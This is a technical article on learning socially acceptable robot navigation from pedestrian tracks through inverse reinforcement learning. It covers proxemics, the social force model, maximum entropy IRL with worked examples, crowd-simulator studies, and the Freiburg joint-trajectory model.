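# Learning how robots should move among pedestrians: inverse reinforcement learning and human comfort

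## Personal space, pedestrian tracks and how a reward is inferred from them

Social robot navigation studies how robots can move through places where people walk, such as museums, hospitals, offices and pavements. Two of its earliest deployments were the museum guides RHINO, in Bonn in 1997, and MINERVA, in Washington in 1998. They served thousands of visitors, but their planners treated those visitors simply as moving obstacles. Much of the field's work since then has been on the harder problem of how a robot can distinguish paths that people mind from those they don't.

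Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes recorded behaviour, here mostly pedestrian tracks, and infers a score that would explain it. The score is called a reward if higher values are better, and its negative is called a cost. A robot can use this score to plan paths in places where no behaviour has been recorded. Engineers often write a cost by hand instead, but this is difficult because few people could say how many extra metres they would walk to stay half a metre further from a stranger, even though they make that trade-off many times a day.

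### Why a collision-free path can still bother people

A robot that cuts 30 cm behind someone reading a departures board may startle them, even if it touches nobody and takes the shortest available route. Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021) survey three decades of such encounters in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*. Robots that don't predict human motion tend to hinder people or block their way. Sometimes robot and person fall into a "reciprocal dance", in which the robot's move surprises the person, the person reacts unpredictably, and the two dither in front of each other.

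The survey states the robot's problem as choosing the path τ that minimises

c(τ) + λ · c_s(τ, others' predicted paths)

Here c is the robot's own cost, such as travel time, c_s is a social cost, and λ is the weight on the social cost. In a shortest-path planner, λ is zero. Mavrogiannis and colleagues deliberately leave c_s undefined because researchers are still studying what it should include.

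The reward could include at least three different things. Comfort is how the robot's movement feels to the person, and the direct way to learn about it is to ask them. Legibility is how easily an observer can tell early on what the robot intends to do. Non-disruption means leaving people's paths and speeds as they would have been without the robot, which a researcher can estimate from tracks without asking anyone. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) has separate questionnaire items on whether the robot kept a safe and comfortable distance, whether it was clear what it was trying to do, and whether it obstructed the person's path.

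Comfort, legibility and avoiding disruption don't always go together. A robot that follows a shopper at two metres may be unpleasant even though it disrupts nothing. One that drives straight across a busy corridor is easy to read but makes everybody step aside. The three also overlap. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) lists comfort and legibility among eight principles and notes that better legibility may improve comfort. Margot Neggers's doctoral experiments, summarised in Eindhoven University of Technology's *Humans and robots need to learn to understand each other* (2023), also suggest a connection. People felt more comfortable when a robot passed farther away and when it passed in front of them. Predictability was also crucial, and a robot that started moving out of sight was less predictable.

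### Hall's distances

Most of the numbers that roboticists use for personal space go back to the anthropologist Edward Hall, in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966). Hall used the word proxemics for the study of how people use space, including the distances they keep from one another. The method was homely. The linguist George Trager stood still while Hall talked to him from different distances, and whenever both agreed that Hall's voice had shifted they measured the gap. This gave eight distances. After more watching of people in company Hall cut them to four, and filled in the descriptions from observation and interviews. In metres, rounded from Hall's feet and inches, they are:

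| Zone | Distance | What Hall found people doing there |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | under 0.45 m | comforting, wrestling, whispering |
| Personal | 0.45 to 1.2 m | talking about personal matters, out to arm's length |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.6 m | impersonal business, working together, casual gatherings |
| Public | beyond 3.6 m | formal speech, keeping back from important figures |

Nearly all the entries in the last column are things people do with each other. *Should a small robot have a small personal space?* (2020) labels the personal zone "conversation between friends" and the social zone "conversation between non-friends", but two strangers crossing a station hall are not having a conversation. When Hall discusses strangers at close quarters, they are in a packed lift or subway car. People inside the intimate zone there hold still, tense their muscles and look away, which removes the intimacy.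 So a distance of 40 cm has no fixed meaning, even among Hall's subjects.

Hall's subjects were mainly middle-class adults from the northeastern seaboard of the United States, many of them in business and the professions. He called the four zones a first approximation and said they did not represent Americans in general, let alone people in general. Later researchers replaced the circles with egg shapes that have more room in front, or with lopsided regions that change as a person moves. Most of the robot experiments, though, had robots approach people. In *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* (2021), Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues wrote that experimental work on how a robot can comfortably avoid a person was still largely missing. Researchers still routinely use Hall's four zones. In *RESONATE* (2026), for example, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues measure the share of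 time a robot spends in each.

### The social force model and the freezing robot

For people in motion the standard description is a different one. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (1995), treat each walker as if forces were acting on them:

change in velocity = (desired velocity − actual velocity)/τ + repulsion from people + repulsion from walls + attractions + random fluctuation

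The first term pulls the walker back towards a preferred speed in the direction of the goal. How quickly it does so depends on τ, here a time, set to 0.5 seconds in the simulations. Preferred speeds averaged 1.34 m/s. Repulsion from another person comes from a potential that decays exponentially with distance, falling by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.3 m. Its contours are ellipses stretched along that person's direction of travel, to leave room for their next step. The model halves the effect of anything outside the walker's field of view. With these rules alone, simulated crowds form lanes on a walkway and take turns at a narrow door, as real crowds do.

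Helbing and Molnár justify the repulsion by saying that pedestrians feel more uncomfortable the closer they get to a stranger. They assumed this discomfort and tested only the movement that the model produces. The model has also worked better for crowds than for individuals. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016) found in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it predicted single pedestrians poorly, particularly while they were getting out of each other's way.

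Forecasting each person separately creates another problem. The further ahead the robot looks, the wider the region where each person might be, and in a crowd those regions soon cover the floor. Every path then looks unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless evasive moves, which is known as the freezing robot problem. A planner can avoid this by expecting people to make room for the robot, as they do for one another. Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), sending a robot across six metres of a university cafeteria at lunchtime in 488 completed runs. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative one, and a common reactive planner failed once the crowd passed 0.55 people per square metre. Mavrogiannis and colleagues point out that even one person nearby can cause the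 same needless swerving and stopping.

### From tracks to a reward

In both of these models someone has to decide how strongly a walker avoids others. IRL estimates it. The method needs a few terms first. A state is the situation at one moment: where the walker is, how fast they are going, where the other people are. An action is what the walker does next, such as stepping to a neighbouring square of a grid or changing velocity. A path x is a whole run of states and actions. A feature is a measurable property of a state or path, such as its length or how near it comes to somebody, and f(x) is the list of all feature values for path x. The cost of a path is a weighted sum of them,

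cost(x) = θ·f(x) = θ₁f₁(x) + θ₂f₂(x) + …

where the weights θ are the unknowns. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. IRL has the behaviour, in the form of recorded demonstrations, and searches for the weights.

Stated that simply, the task has no single answer. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that setting every weight to zero makes all paths equally good, so any demonstration is optimal. People also dawdle and change their minds, so there may be no useful set of weights under which everything they did was the best choice. The paper's method, maximum entropy IRL, handles both difficulties by assigning a probability to every path instead of looking for a single best one. The derivation takes three steps.

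The first is feature matching. Let f_D be the average of f over the demonstrations. The model must assign probabilities p(x) so that its own average is the same:

E[f] = f_D

Abbeel and Ng explained in 2004 why matching f_D is useful. If the true cost is a weighted sum of the features, the average cost depends only on the average features. Behaviour that matches f_D therefore has the same average cost as the demonstrators' behaviour, whatever their weights were.

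Many distributions satisfy that condition, and the second step chooses among them. The principle of maximum entropy says to take the most spread-out one, the one that favours no path beyond what the features require. So maximise −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx subject to two constraints, that the probabilities add up to one and that E[f] = f_D. Attach a multiplier α to the first constraint and multipliers θ to the second, and set the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero:

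−log p(x) − 1 − α − θ·f(x) = 0

Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = exp(−θ·f(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum (or integral) of exp(−θ·f(x)) over all paths and makes the total equal one. The multipliers have become the cost weights. Two paths of equal cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides a path's probability by about 2.7. Ziebart and colleagues write the formula with a reward, so their exponent has a plus sign.

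The third step finds θ. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations under this formula is

L(θ) = −θ·f_D − log Z

and its gradient is

∂L/∂θ = E[f] − f_D

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the model's feature average minus the average in the demonstrations. If the model's paths come closer to people than the recorded ones did, the closeness component is positive, so the weight on closeness goes up and close paths become less likely. The adjustment stops when the averages agree, which is the feature-matching condition, so the maximum-entropy solution and the maximum-likelihood fit are the same.

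E[f] takes the most computation, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. On a grid or a road network, Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every path. One pass backwards from the destination computes how likely each action is in each state, and one pass forwards adds up the expected visits to each state. They tested the method on taxi drivers rather than pedestrians, using GPS traces from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. No such shortcut exists for smooth continuous trajectories, so Kretzschmar and colleagues, who model the joint trajectories of everyone in an encounter, draw random samples instead.

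The formula above assigns probabilities to whole paths, so equally good paths are equally likely. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The formula gives each route a probability of one third. Earlier IRL models that assign probabilities action by action split the choice evenly at the first fork, so the lone route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each, only because of where the routes divide.

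### A worked example with two paths

People walk past someone standing beside a walkway. The direct path comes within 0.5 m of that person, and the wide path comes within 1 m but is 1 m longer. Closeness here is 1/d², where d is the distance at the nearest point. Kretzschmar and colleagues use the same quantity but add it up over the whole encounter.

| Path | Closeness (1/d²) | Extra length (m) | Cost |
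|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 0 | 4θ_closeness |
| Wide | 1 | 1 | θ_closeness + θ_length |

Say 75% of walkers take the wide path. The model makes the wide path exp(3θ_closeness − θ_length) times as likely as the direct one, and in the recordings it is three times as likely, so

3θ_closeness − θ_length = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

That is one equation with two unknowns, so different pairs of weights can satisfy it. Weights of 0.37 on closeness and 0 on length describe walkers who don't mind extra distance at all. Weights of 0.70 and 1 describe walkers who mind it a good deal and dislike closeness nearly twice as much as the first group. Both pairs reproduce the 75% exactly. Recording more walkers at this spot would not show which pair is right, because the recordings determine only the probability of each choice.

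The learning procedure does not reveal this. If both weights start at zero, each path has probability one half. The model's average closeness is then 2.5, against a demonstrated 1.75, and its average extra length is 0.5, against 0.75. The gradient is (0.75, −0.25), so the procedure raises the weight on closeness and lowers the weight on length. After many small steps, the weights settle at about 0.33 and −0.11. The fit is perfect, but the negative length weight, taken literally, means that these people enjoy walking further.

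The choice between the weights matters when the robot moves to a second spot, where the wide path adds 3 m instead of 1 m. With weights of 0.37 and 0, the model predicts that 75% of people will go wide there. With 0.70 and 1, it predicts about 29%. A robot planning with the first pair would take the long detour, while one planning with the second would go straight past, yet the original recordings fit both pairs equally well. Tracks from the second spot would supply a second equation and so determine the weights. A learned cost therefore depends on how varied the recorded situations were. When two features always rise and fall together in the recordings, the split between their weights depends on the starting point or on an extra preference the programmer built in, such as one for small weights.

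The maximum entropy model at least rules out the all-zero reward. That reward makes every demonstration optimal, but under this model it predicts that walkers split evenly between the paths, and they didn't.

### Recordings and scores

Studies in this area often use two collections of pedestrian tracks. The ETH recordings, which Pellegrini and colleagues published in 2009, include a hotel entrance. Kretzschmar and colleagues obtained 71 encounters, each with three to five pedestrians, from 12 minutes at that entrance. The UCY recordings, named after the University of Cyprus, show a shopping street and a university campus. They come from work by Lerner and colleagues, who in 2007 used video of crowds to build a database of navigation rules. Both collections give the positions of ordinary people over time, but they include no robots and no reports of how the people felt.

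Researchers therefore judge a model trained on such tracks by how well it reproduces them, and three imitation metrics are usual.

Displacement error is the distance in metres between a predicted position and the recorded one, either averaged over the forecast or taken at its end. It is easy to understand and works for any method, but it is a poor measure when pedestrians choose between distinct routes. Suppose half of all walkers pass an obstacle 1 m to the left and half pass 1 m to the right. A forecast that always goes left is off by 0 m half the time and 2 m the other half, an average of 1 m. A forecast straight through the obstacle is also off by 1 m on average. The score also depends on what information the model is given in advance. Kretzschmar and colleagues gave every method they compared the pedestrians' final recorded positions as goals, but a robot in a corridor does not have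 this information.

Feature difference is the gap between E[f] and f_D on the chosen features. It shows whether the learning worked, but it favours methods that minimise it directly, as Kretzschmar and colleagues say of their own comparison. It also does not measure anything outside the feature list.

Likelihood is the probability a model assigns to paths held back from training, usually reported as an average logarithm. A model scores well if it assigns the right probabilities to going left and going right. In the taxi study, the maximum entropy model scored −6.85 and the action-by-action model −7.91. In natural logarithms, that difference makes a typical withheld route about 2.9 times as probable under the maximum entropy model. Many planners and simulators produce a single path without probabilities, so likelihood can't be calculated for them.

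### What the method takes for granted

Getting from a good imitation score to a robot that people are glad to share a corridor with takes four assumptions.

Inferring one set of cost weights from a few hundred pooled tracks assumes that the walkers had roughly the same preferences and that those preferences are stable. Mavrogiannis and colleagues list exceptions, such as people on their phones, people in a rush and people with different ideas of personal space, and observe that much existing work assumes everyone plans alike. Hall thought that the distance people keep depended decisively on how they feel towards each other at the time.

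The features must capture what pedestrians respond to. If people give way to a pram or avoid walking between a couple, but the feature list contains only distance and speed, the fitting procedure will account for that behaviour by adjusting the distance weight, and the model's feature averages will still match those in the recorded tracks.

Findings about personal space between people also need to hold between people and robots, but the evidence that they do is mixed. *Should a small robot have a small personal space?* reports that most participants in earlier trials kept a distance from robots within Hall's personal zone, but that it was still unknown how far this reflected their own space and how far it reflected a space they imagined the robot to have. In *Come Closer* (2023), people who spoke to a stationary robot receptionist stood between 0.41 and 1.47 m away, while those who interacted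 without speech stood between 0.23 and 2.08 m away, across three of Hall's zones. The robot's appearance also matters. Trautman and colleagues' first robot, a camera and a laptop on a wheeled base, went almost unnoticed in the busier cafeteria crowds until they gave it the bulk of a human torso, a head and a sun hat.

Lastly, for this approach to work, robots that move like people must make people comfortable. People pass close to each other in narrow places because they have to, and their tracks show how close they came but not whether they were annoyed. Closeness doesn't reliably mean discomfort, either. In the cramped scenes that Trepella and colleagues staged, one family of controllers spent much of its time in the intimate zone, yet across their trials it was often among those participants liked best. IRL also recovers only the costs that people's recorded choices reveal. In the two-path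 example, θ_closeness measures what the people walking by would give up to keep their distance. It doesn't measure the discomfort of the person standing beside the walkway, whom a robot might disturb, because that person made no choice that the recordings could show.

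## Crowd simulators: which features the reward should contain

IRL can only learn preferences that its features can express. Two paths with the same feature values have the same reward whatever the weights are, so no amount of data will teach a robot to prefer one of them. *Learning Early Social Maneuvers for Enhanced Social Navigation* (2024) notes that in early applications to social navigation, researchers wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features fixed in advance. Some of them tested their features in crowd simulators, where adding or removing people takes little effort.

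### A robot in a simulated crowd

Henry, Vollmer and colleagues (2010), in *Learning to Navigate Through Crowded Environments*, wanted robots to follow the paths people would take through malls and airports. They describe a shopper who plans a route from what she knows of the mall, moves with the crowd, and changes her mind when a passage is more crowded than she expected. They assume she is minimising, perhaps unconsciously, a weighted sum of factors, some of which she can observe only nearby.

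Their planner divides the floor into a grid. A state is a cell plus one of eight headings, 45 degrees apart, and an action is a move into another cell. Each action has 17 features:

- Four describe density, the number of people per unit of floor. Each stands for a range of densities, and exactly one of them equals 1 while the others equal 0.
- Twelve describe flow, the average movement of people in the nearby cells. There are four ranges of direction relative to the walker's own, from the same way to head-on, and three ranges of speed within each.
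- One is the distance between the two cells.

Dividing density into ranges lets a weighted sum represent a curve. With four ranges, the penalty can be near zero for a thin crowd and large for a packed one. With a single density feature, the penalty would have to rise by the same amount from one person per square metre to two as from none to one.

### Learning from people who can't see the whole hall

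The original form of maximum entropy IRL assumes that the walker knows every feature value and that the values stay constant along the path. Neither is true in a crowd. Suppose someone heads for the left-hand exit, finds it jammed and leaves by the right-hand one instead. The recording contains their path but not their original plan, so an algorithm that assumes they knew about the jam from the start would wrongly infer that they prefer longer routes.

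Henry and colleagues therefore replay each recorded path one time step at a time. At each step they fill in the crowd features in a small window around the walker and use prior estimates everywhere else. They then compute how often the current weights would lead the walker to move from cell i to cell j:

D_ij = Z_i · exp(−θ·f_ij) · Z′_j / Z′_start

Here Z_i is the sum of exp(−cost) over all paths from the walker's position to i, Z′_j is the same sum over paths from j to the goal, and Z′_start is the sum over all complete paths. The comparison with the recording covers only the next H steps, on the assumption that the walker keeps to one plan for that long. Then the weights change:

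θ_new = θ_old · exp(−γ(f_observed − f_expected))

where γ is a step size that gradually shrinks. If walkers make some kind of move more often than the model expects, its cost falls.

Since this rule multiplies the old weight by a positive number, a weight that starts above zero stays above zero. The procedure therefore can't produce a negative weight on length, as ordinary gradient steps did in the two-path example. It also can't represent an attraction, so walking with the flow can have a low cost but can't add reward. The learned costs were positive but low for people moving in the walker's direction, and much higher for people moving in other directions.

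### Estimating the crowd beyond the sensors

A robot in a mall sees only a small part of it, but planning a route requires a cost for every cell. Henry and colleagues estimate the features of unseen cells with Gaussian processes, which estimate a smooth surface from scattered measurements and give an uncertainty at each point. They use one Gaussian process for crowd density and one for each of the two components of crowd flow.

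They first fit the processes to ordinary simulated traffic to map average conditions. While the robot is moving, it subtracts the map's values from its sensor measurements, fits a second set of processes to the differences, and adds the result back to the map. Suppose the map has 0.5 people per square metre throughout a hall and the robot measures 0.9 at one spot. If a measurement's influence fades over a typical distance of 2 m, the estimate 2 m away rises to about 0.74, while 6 m away it stays at 0.50. Pooling the new measurement with the earlier data would have diluted it, even though it is much better evidence of the present crowd.

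A standard search algorithm, A*, then finds the cheapest route to the goal. The robot repeats the search whenever new sensor readings arrive.

### What the simulator tests measured

The tests took place in a crowd simulator that Treuille and colleagues had built for computer graphics. For various starts and goals, Henry and colleagues took the simulator's own path for a pedestrian as the correct answer. They compared it with their planner's path and with the shortest path, by finding the distance from each position on one path to the nearest position on the other. The averages over six runs, for which the paper states no unit, were:

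| Distance from the simulated pedestrian's path | Shortest path | Learned path |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Maximum | 3.3 | 2.3 |

The learned planner was about 36% closer on average than the shortest path, and 30% closer at the worst point, in a scene not used in its training. But there were only six runs, the paper reports no spread, and the shortest path is a weak baseline because it ignores people. A planner with sensible hand-written costs for density and flow might have done as well.

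These figures measure resemblance to one simulated pedestrian in a crowded scene, so they are sometimes hard to connect with the paper's main finding, that the robot moves with the flow of a crowd and takes the shortest path when nobody is around. The evidence for those two behaviours comes from pictures of individual runs. In one, three streams of people share a walkway, with the middle stream coming towards the robot and the outer two going its way. The shortest path runs straight into the oncoming stream, and the robot joins an outer one instead.

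Partway through that run, the part of the robot's planned path beyond its sensor range returns to the middle of the hall. Henry and colleagues present this as a return to the shortest path in the absence of crowd flows. But the oncoming stream was still there, and when the robot advanced far enough to detect it, it stayed with the outer stream. The picture therefore shows how the robot plans without information about people, not how it behaves when it can see that a hall is empty.

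### Comparing lists of features

Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds*, objected that researchers were choosing features ad hoc, without checking the alternatives or their effect on the robot's task. They built software to make such comparisons and used it to evaluate two IRL approaches with several feature sets in large-scale simulations. They proposed objective and subjective measures of performance. The subjective ones used quantities such as proxemic distances, which a program can calculate without surveying people.

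Baghi and Dudek (2021) report in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their features combined information about how nearby pedestrians were moving, and that learned weights did better than manually tuned ones. This is a reason to learn the weights once the features are chosen, but it is much weaker evidence for the choice of features, since learned weights can beat manually tuned ones even when the features leave out something that people care about.

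A more direct test is to remove a feature and see what gets worse. Ramon-Vigo, Perez-Higueras and colleagues (2015) did this in *Analyzing the relevance of features for a social navigation task*, using a real telepresence robot, which lets a remote visitor move around and talk to people. The visitor sat in another room and watched through the robot's camera as it drove up to a standing person, past two others, and back again. A hidden operator steered the robot and sometimes made it misbehave on purpose, but the visitor believed it was driving itself. The visitor held down a key whenever the robot seemed to be acting wrongly.

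The four sessions, each with one visitor, produced 48 runs in total. Ramon-Vigo and colleagues then trained a classifier to reproduce the key presses from six features, each averaged over one second. Four described the robot's relation to the closest person: distance, relative velocity, relative orientation (how the two were turned with respect to each other) and angle (the direction in which one lay from the other). The other two were the robot's own forward and turning speeds. The classifier, AdaBoost, combines many very simple rules that each compare one feature with a threshold. The question of which features are informative is the same as in IRL, although this method is not IRL and produces no reward for planning.

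The table shows how often the classifier agreed with the visitor, first on moments of bad behaviour and then on moments of acceptable behaviour, in the runs where the two bystanders stood in one arrangement.

| Features | Approaching the person | Going back |
|---|---|---|
| All four relational features | 93%, 90% | 67%, 87% |
| Without angle | 84%, 94% | 90%, 62% |
| Without orientation | 76%, 79% | 67%, 80% |
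| All four, plus the robot's speeds | 93%, 97% | 94%, 93% |
| Without angle, plus speeds | 99%, 97% | 88%, 88% |
| Without orientation, plus speeds | 93%, 89% | 87%, 90% |

Ramon-Vigo and colleagues conclude that orientation matters more than angle both on the way there and on the way back. The results for the way there support this, since removing orientation lowers the average of the two agreement percentages from 91.5% to 77.5%, while removing angle lowers it only to 89%. On the way back the difference is small, and it slightly favours angle when the robot's speeds are included.

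Including the speeds also reduces the effect of removing orientation. On the approach, removing orientation causes a drop of 14 points without the speeds but only 4 with them. Presumably a robot approaching someone awkwardly also tends to drive differently, so its speed carries some of the same information as the orientation.

When the researchers pooled every run and every arrangement of bystanders, the classifier using the four relational features did worse than a coin toss, agreeing with the labels on 46% of the bad moments and 19% of the acceptable ones. They infer that the features must include the social situation. That is plausible, but the better results came after both separating the two directions of travel and keeping to a single arrangement, so it isn't clear which change helped more. Another limitation is that the labels came from four people watching a screen, not from the person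 the robot was driving towards.

### What happens when a feature is missing

A later paper from the same group, *A Framework for Modelling Local Human-Robot Interactions based on unsupervised learning* (Ramón-Vigo, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues, 2016), describes an expert steering a robot up to a standing person. The direction the person faced clearly mattered. If the person was looking towards the robot, the expert took the shortest path. If the person's back was turned, the robot tended to approach in a curve. A reward that includes distance but not direction cannot represent this difference.

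In the earlier example, the direct path has a closeness of 4, and the wide path has a closeness of 1 and is 1 m longer. If half of all walkers take the wide path when the standing person is facing them, and 90% take it when the person's back is turned, a model with a separate closeness weight for each case fits exactly. With the weight on length fixed at 1, the closeness weights are 0.33 for people facing the walker and 1.07 for people facing away.

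Now leave direction out, so that one weight has to serve for both cases, and fit it to recordings from two places where the same walkers behave in the same way:

| Recordings | Backs turned | Walkers going wide | Fitted closeness weight | Longest detour worth making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway platform | 80% | 82% | 0.84 | 2.5 m |
| Hotel foyer | 20% | 58% | 0.44 | 1.3 m |

The last column shows how much extra distance a robot using that weight would travel to pass at 1 m instead of 0.5 m. The true figures are 1 m for someone facing the robot and 3.2 m for someone facing away, and neither model matches either figure. The two weights differ only because bystanders in the foyers and on the platforms faced different ways, but someone comparing them might conclude that people in foyers mind closeness about half as much as people on platforms.

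The missing feature here is closeness to someone whose back is turned. It is high only when ordinary closeness is high, so the fit adds its effect to the closeness weight. If a missing feature is unrelated to every feature on the list, the fitted weights don't reflect its effect at all. Suppose everyone passes behind a person reading a notice, although the path in front is just as long and just as close. A model that ignores which way the person is facing gives each path a probability of one half.

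Feature matching doesn't reveal either problem, since the averages still agree. Likelihood is a little more useful, because on the platform the average log-likelihood rises from −0.47 without direction to −0.40 with it. But a researcher can make that comparison only after thinking of direction and measuring it.

Something similar may have happened in Henry and colleagues' simulator. Their introduction lists a preference for walking on the right or left among the things people trade off, but none of the 17 features represents it. In one pictured run the robot keeps right, and they attribute this to the low penalty for moving with the crowd, which was on the right. If the simulated walkers had any preference for that side, the weights on flow would have absorbed part of it, and a robot using those weights would have no reason to keep right in an empty corridor. The features also don't include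 distance to any individual, so the reward accounts for personal space only through the penalty for density.

Features for places and groups can matter as well. *SPENCER* (Triebel, Arras and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot meant to guide passengers through Schiphol airport in Amsterdam. Video from the airport showed that passengers typically keep clear of the area near information monitors. If distance to people were the only social feature, inverse reinforcement learning would attribute some of that clearance to a preference for staying away from the people reading the monitors. The project's learned cost map assigns high costs around individuals and along the links between people who belong together.

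Neural networks can do some of the work of choosing features. Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a reward map from the trajectories of the people nearby and the geometry of the scene. A network can find combinations of features that nobody specified, but it can only use information that its inputs contain. If the trajectories contain only positions, they don't show which way a motionless person is facing.

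### Whose preferences a simulator contains

Triebel and colleagues tested their IRL method in a pedestrian simulator because trying the real robot in large crowds was too costly. A simulator also allows a fair check of an algorithm, because researchers can compare what it learns with the programmed rules that produced the behaviour. But they go wrong when they treat the results as facts about pedestrians.

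In Henry and colleagues' experiments, one simulator supplied the demonstrations, the map of average traffic, the crowd that reacted to the robot and the path that counted as correct. Its pedestrians are programmed to minimise cost functions that a programmer can adjust, so they automatically satisfy IRL's assumption that walkers minimise a cost. The tests show that the method can partly reproduce such behaviour from a limited view of the crowd, but people in a mall may not choose their paths this way.

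The same problem affects the choice of features. IRL trained on tracks from the social force model would learn that people care less about whoever is behind them, but only because Helbing and Molnár wrote that rule into the model. If a simulator has no rule about which way bystanders face, that direction will appear irrelevant in every comparison of feature sets, and a researcher could cite good scores as a reason to drop it. Triebel and colleagues based their simulator on models from computational social science, so its rules are less arbitrary, but IRL still can't recover a preference that those models omit.

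Henry and colleagues' simulator also represented the robot as one more person, so the crowd made room for it. Real crowds may not, especially if they overlook the robot, as Trautman and colleagues' cafeteria crowds did at first. Simulated pedestrians also can't report whether they are comfortable, and Henry and colleagues only conjecture that their approach would be more socially acceptable. They cite work by Kirby and colleagues in which people clearly preferred a robot that moved in a more human-like way, but each of those people was walking with the robot, while most people in a mall would be strangers passing it.

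## The Freiburg model: how people and robot avoid each other jointly

Pedestrians change course in response to a robot, and the robot then has to respond to them. If a planner forecasts the pedestrians' paths first and then plans around them, the robot's plan can make the forecast wrong. A group at the University of Freiburg avoided this problem by predicting the paths of everyone in an encounter together, including the robot. The robot then follows its own predicted path.

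*Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories for Socially Compliant Navigation* (Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2012) presented the first version of the model. In *Teaching mobile robots to cooperatively navigate in populated environments* (Kuderer, Kretzschmar and Burgard, 2013), the robot learned while a person drove it by remote control. *Learning to predict trajectories of cooperatively navigating agents* (Kretzschmar, Kuderer and Burgard, 2014) added discrete decisions to the model. The fullest descriptions are Markus Kuderer's doctoral thesis, *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation* (2015), and the 2016 journal paper by Kretzschmar and colleagues.

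### A whole encounter as one trajectory

Instead of scoring one walker's path, the model scores a composite trajectory, which is the list of everyone's paths over time:

x = (x₁(t), x₂(t), …, xₙ(t))

The probability of a joint trajectory x has the maximum entropy form, exp(−θ·f(x)) / Z, but f(x) now adds up the features of all n people. If everybody's time has the same weight, a manoeuvre that saves the robot two seconds but delays a pedestrian by three makes the encounter worse overall.

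Henry and colleagues described movement as steps between grid cells. The Freiburg group wanted to include speeds and accelerations, but a grid that covers these quickly becomes too large, so they used splines. A spline here is a chain of cubic curves joined at control points. Each control point holds four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. Neighbouring curves share a control point, so position and velocity never jump. A path of three curves has four control points, so it takes 17 numbers, including one for the total travel time. An encounter between four people takes 68.

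The cost of an encounter has five continuous features. A dot over x means its rate of change, so ẋ is velocity and ẍ is acceleration.

| Feature | Formula | Tendency it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Σᵢ Tᵢ | reaching the goal soon |
| Acceleration | Σᵢ ∫ ‖ẍᵢ(t)‖² dt | saving effort |
| Velocity | Σᵢ ∫ ‖ẋᵢ(t)‖² dt | not walking uncomfortably fast |
| Distance to others | Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ∫ 1/‖xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)‖² dt | keeping clear of people |
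| Distance to obstacles | Σᵢ ∫ 1/‖xᵢ(t) − oᵢ(t)‖² dt | keeping clear of walls and furniture |

Tᵢ is the travel time of person i and oᵢ is the nearest point of an obstacle.

Time and velocity together determine a preferred speed. Over a straight path of length L at steady speed v, the time feature is L/v and the velocity feature is vL. Their weighted sum is lowest at

v = √(θ_time / θ_velocity)

A ratio of 1.8 between the weights gives 1.34 m/s, the average preferred speed in Helbing and Molnár's simulations, and a ratio of 0.25 gives 0.5 m/s, about the speed of the Freiburg wheelchair.

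The distance feature treats hurrying past someone as less of an intrusion than going by slowly at the same distance. If two people pass each other in straight lines at relative speed v, and the gap between them at its narrowest is d, the integral comes to π/(vd) for each of them. At 2 m/s and half a metre this is about 3.1, and doubling either the gap or the speed halves it. That may describe pedestrians well enough, but people may not like a heavy wheelchair to hurry past them. The velocity feature doesn't help much, since it penalises speed equally whether or not anybody is near. The distance feature is also the same in front of a person as behind, so these five features could not represent the curved approach to a person's turned back that Ramón-Vigo and colleagues saw in their expert's driving.

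### Passing on the left or on the right

Two people who meet head-on can each keep right or each keep left. Both ways can be smooth and comfortable, but anything halfway between them is a collision. Kretzschmar and colleagues therefore sort composite trajectories into homotopy classes. Two trajectories belong to the same class if one can be bent gradually into the other without anyone going through an obstacle or another person.

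The model treats behaviour as a choice in two stages. The group of walkers first settles on a class ψ, and then on one trajectory within it:

p(x) = P(ψ) · p_ψ(x)

The second factor uses the five continuous features, with the same weights in every class. The first has the same exponential form but its own features and weights:

P(ψ) = exp(−θ_class · f_class(ψ)) / Z_class

One of the class features records the passing side. As two people pass, the line from one to the other, seen from above, turns anticlockwise if both keep right and clockwise if both keep left. The sum of the angles it turns through, taken over all pairs, shows which side people favour. With a suitable weight on this feature, the model can reproduce a local custom. Another feature counts how often somebody walks through a group. An agent goes between two companions if it passes them on opposite sides, so the two angles have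 opposite signs. The robot can only use this feature if it can tell who belongs together, and none of the experiments in the 2016 paper tests it separately. The last feature is the cost of the best trajectory in the class, which makes awkward classes less likely.

Suppose 70% of pairs in an empty corridor keep right, and the best trajectories on the two sides have the same cost. Keeping right is then 70/30 ≈ 2.33 times as likely as keeping left. If keeping right scores +1 and keeping left scores −1, the weight on the passing side is −0.42. Now suppose a cupboard raises the cost of keeping right by 1, and the weight on cost is also 1. The ratio falls to 2.33 × exp(−1) ≈ 0.86, so about 46% of pairs still keep right, whereas a fixed rule to keep right would send all of them past the cupboard.

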